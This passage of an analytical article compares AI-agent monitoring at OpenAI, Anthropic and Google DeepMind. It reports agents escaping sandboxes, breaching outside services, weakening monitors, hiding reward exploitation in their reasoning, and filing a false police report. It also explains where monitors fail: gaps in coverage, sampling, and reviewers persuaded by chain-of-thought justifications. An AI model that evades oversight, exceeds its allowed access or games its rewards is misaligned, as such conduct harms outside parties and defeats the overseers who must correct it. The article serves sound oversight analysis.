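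When paging is on, urgent alerts usually reach a person within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the workload automatically. However, Diario TI (2026) reports that outside the training of the most advanced models, alerts reach people only during working hours, and that alerts to people are off for internal Codex traffic. In the October cases, agents weakened monitors during internal coding work, where these alerts are missing.

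OpenAI's monitoring coverage is otherwise broad. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system covers all internal Codex traffic, as well as all reinforcement learning and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It covers most workloads for less capable models that OpenAI still rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that it monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

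The version for customers doesn't routinely send suspicious cases to OpenAI's reviewers, but it can pause some conversations, and companies can have alerts sent to their own security staff. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an action may already be complete when the monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo it.

During training, OpenAI avoids penalising what its monitors detect, so that models don't learn to hide their misconduct. When a monitor flags an example, the company keeps the example and leaves its reward unchanged. The misbehaviour is therefore still rewarded and may become more common. The US practices of October 2026 warn against both rewarding misbehaviour and teaching models to hide it. OpenAI has chosen to avoid the second, which would make its monitors less effective. OpenAI's August plan includes separate reward models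 that discourage misaligned behaviour, but these could also give models an incentive to hide it if they read the chain of thought.

### A replay and a live escape

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from July. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of this result.

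The test was also retrospective. OpenAI ran it after spending months studying the incident and using what it learned to improve its detection of such behaviour. The July agents were also unusually easy to catch, because they described their deception openly in their chains of thought and, Wijk and colleagues found, showed little interest in manipulating them. Replaying one known attack doesn't provide a false-alarm rate, and false alarms are one reason OpenAI limits the alerts it sends to people.

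OpenAI said that the warning would have given responders time to act "well before our models were able to access external services". This is hard to reconcile with the timeline in its incident report. Hugging Face's systems first disclosed internal data at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and 30 hours before that was 22:38 on 9 July. By 08:30 on 9 July, agents had run code in a workspace that another organisation was renting from a cloud provider, and by 18:59 they had used leaked credentials to upload data to a further service. An alert would have had to come at least 44 hours before the breach to precede both events. OpenAI's "more than 30 hours" could mean 44, but the company would probably have given the larger number.

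The replay also can't show how people would have responded to the alert. In June, they investigated and let the test continue.

A case from 20 September provides better evidence, because the monitors had to detect it as it happened. An agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post and reached a public chatbot from an environment that was meant to have no internet access. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* attributes this to a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

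But according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. Under its August plan, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. By that standard, the run should have stopped less than an hour after the escape.

OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by the same route, and the monitors had not given all of them the expected severity. In some, the monitors had accurate data but treated the agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as evidence that it hadn't reached the outside service, although its requests had gone out. OpenAI responded by adding two independent blocks, either of which should close the route on its own, and by restricting DNS requests to an approved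 list. It also paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

The September figures also come from OpenAI, and readers can infer little from a single fast detection about the cases its monitors missed. On 18 June, one of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, when it reviewed its models' past activity.

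### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic describes its monitoring in its August 2026 risk report, which uses data up to 15 July. According to Diario TI's summary, an automated system reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, using models weaker than the ones they monitor. A separate monitor searches training data for attempts to earn rewards by cheating, and Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against that monitor's findings. This serves the same purpose as OpenAI's decision to leave rewards unchanged.

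Anthropic also says that most high-risk internal use takes place where monitors can observe it, but gives no percentage. It reviews only 0.2% of some traffic, including the cybersecurity evaluations in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. If each instance has an independent 0.2% chance of selection, there must be nearly 350 instances for an even chance of reviewing at least one. A sample this small can roughly show how common a frequent problem is, but it will usually miss a rare, serious event. One of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September.

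Google DeepMind published a plan in June that treats agents as potential insider threats, like employees who might misuse their access. It proposes measuring a monitoring system by how much activity it covers, how well it detects problems and how quickly someone responds. A prototype monitor reviewed about a million coding tasks after agents had done them and became the basis for a live monitor of the company's Gemini Spark agent. Most of the events the prototype flagged came from misunderstandings or overeagerness, as in Anthropic's log of its agents' misbehaviour. An executive told Fortune that parts of the plan were already in use, but the company hasn't said which.

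| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of review | During the work, but without holding actions back | After the fact | After the fact in the prototype; live for Gemini Spark |
| Reported coverage | All training runs and evaluations of the most capable models; all internal Codex traffic | Most high-risk internal use; 0.2% of some other traffic | About a million tasks in the prototype |
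| Human response | Usually within 15 minutes where paging is on | Days later, according to METR | Not reported |
| Published test of a real or replayed escape | One live case and one replay | None reported | None reported |
| Published outside review | METR and Redwood Research | METR | None found by Diario TI |

The table compares what the companies have published, not how good their monitors are. OpenAI has described more failures than Google DeepMind, but it has also published more and allowed outsiders to test its system.

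Outside reviewers found gaps in coverage and simple ways to turn off monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic, though OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems in its system. In October, METR concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the safeguards. That conclusion will need revising as the models improve. Both companies could remove confidential information from METR's reviews before publication.

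All three developers depend heavily on reading the chain of thought, and all warn that this may stop working. OpenAI says that models such as Astra have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals, and that it has seen agents continue to exploit their rewards while hiding this in their reasoning.

Even honest reasoning can mislead a monitor. In an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, METR found that a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it couldn't. The monitor apparently accepted justifications in the reasoning. The October agents also justified their actions in their reasoning, so this weakness may be common. A developer could run the same monitor with and without the chain of thought and investigate any action that either run flags. This would probably cause more false alarms, but the method would be easy to test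 on existing transcripts.

### Heartbeats, attestation and shadow monitors in use

None of these accounts reports that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind uses heartbeats or hardware attestation to protect the monitors of its agents. The companies may still use them, since all three run large computing systems in which automatic health checks are routine, and a company may prefer to keep its security details private. But outsiders have no evidence that silencing or altering a monitor at any of the three would trigger an alarm.

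OpenAI comes closest to reporting a shadow monitor, because its network logs provide a second record of what an agent did. Comparing the two records helps investigate a suspicious case, whereas a full shadow monitor would watch all activity independently and raise its own alarms. OpenAI's security tools worked separately from its misalignment monitors, and in July only the security tools were running. The company hasn't reported that it continuously compares the two systems' findings.

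OpenAI's August plan also includes automated probers that regularly test whether its security controls work. These resemble test events, although OpenAI doesn't say whether the probers check that an alert reaches a person.

The layers in OpenAI's system may share blind spots, as language models often do, and a later layer normally receives only what an earlier one has passed on. None of the three companies has reported how often two of its monitors miss the same misbehaviour. They probably have enough recorded incidents and test cases to calculate this rate.
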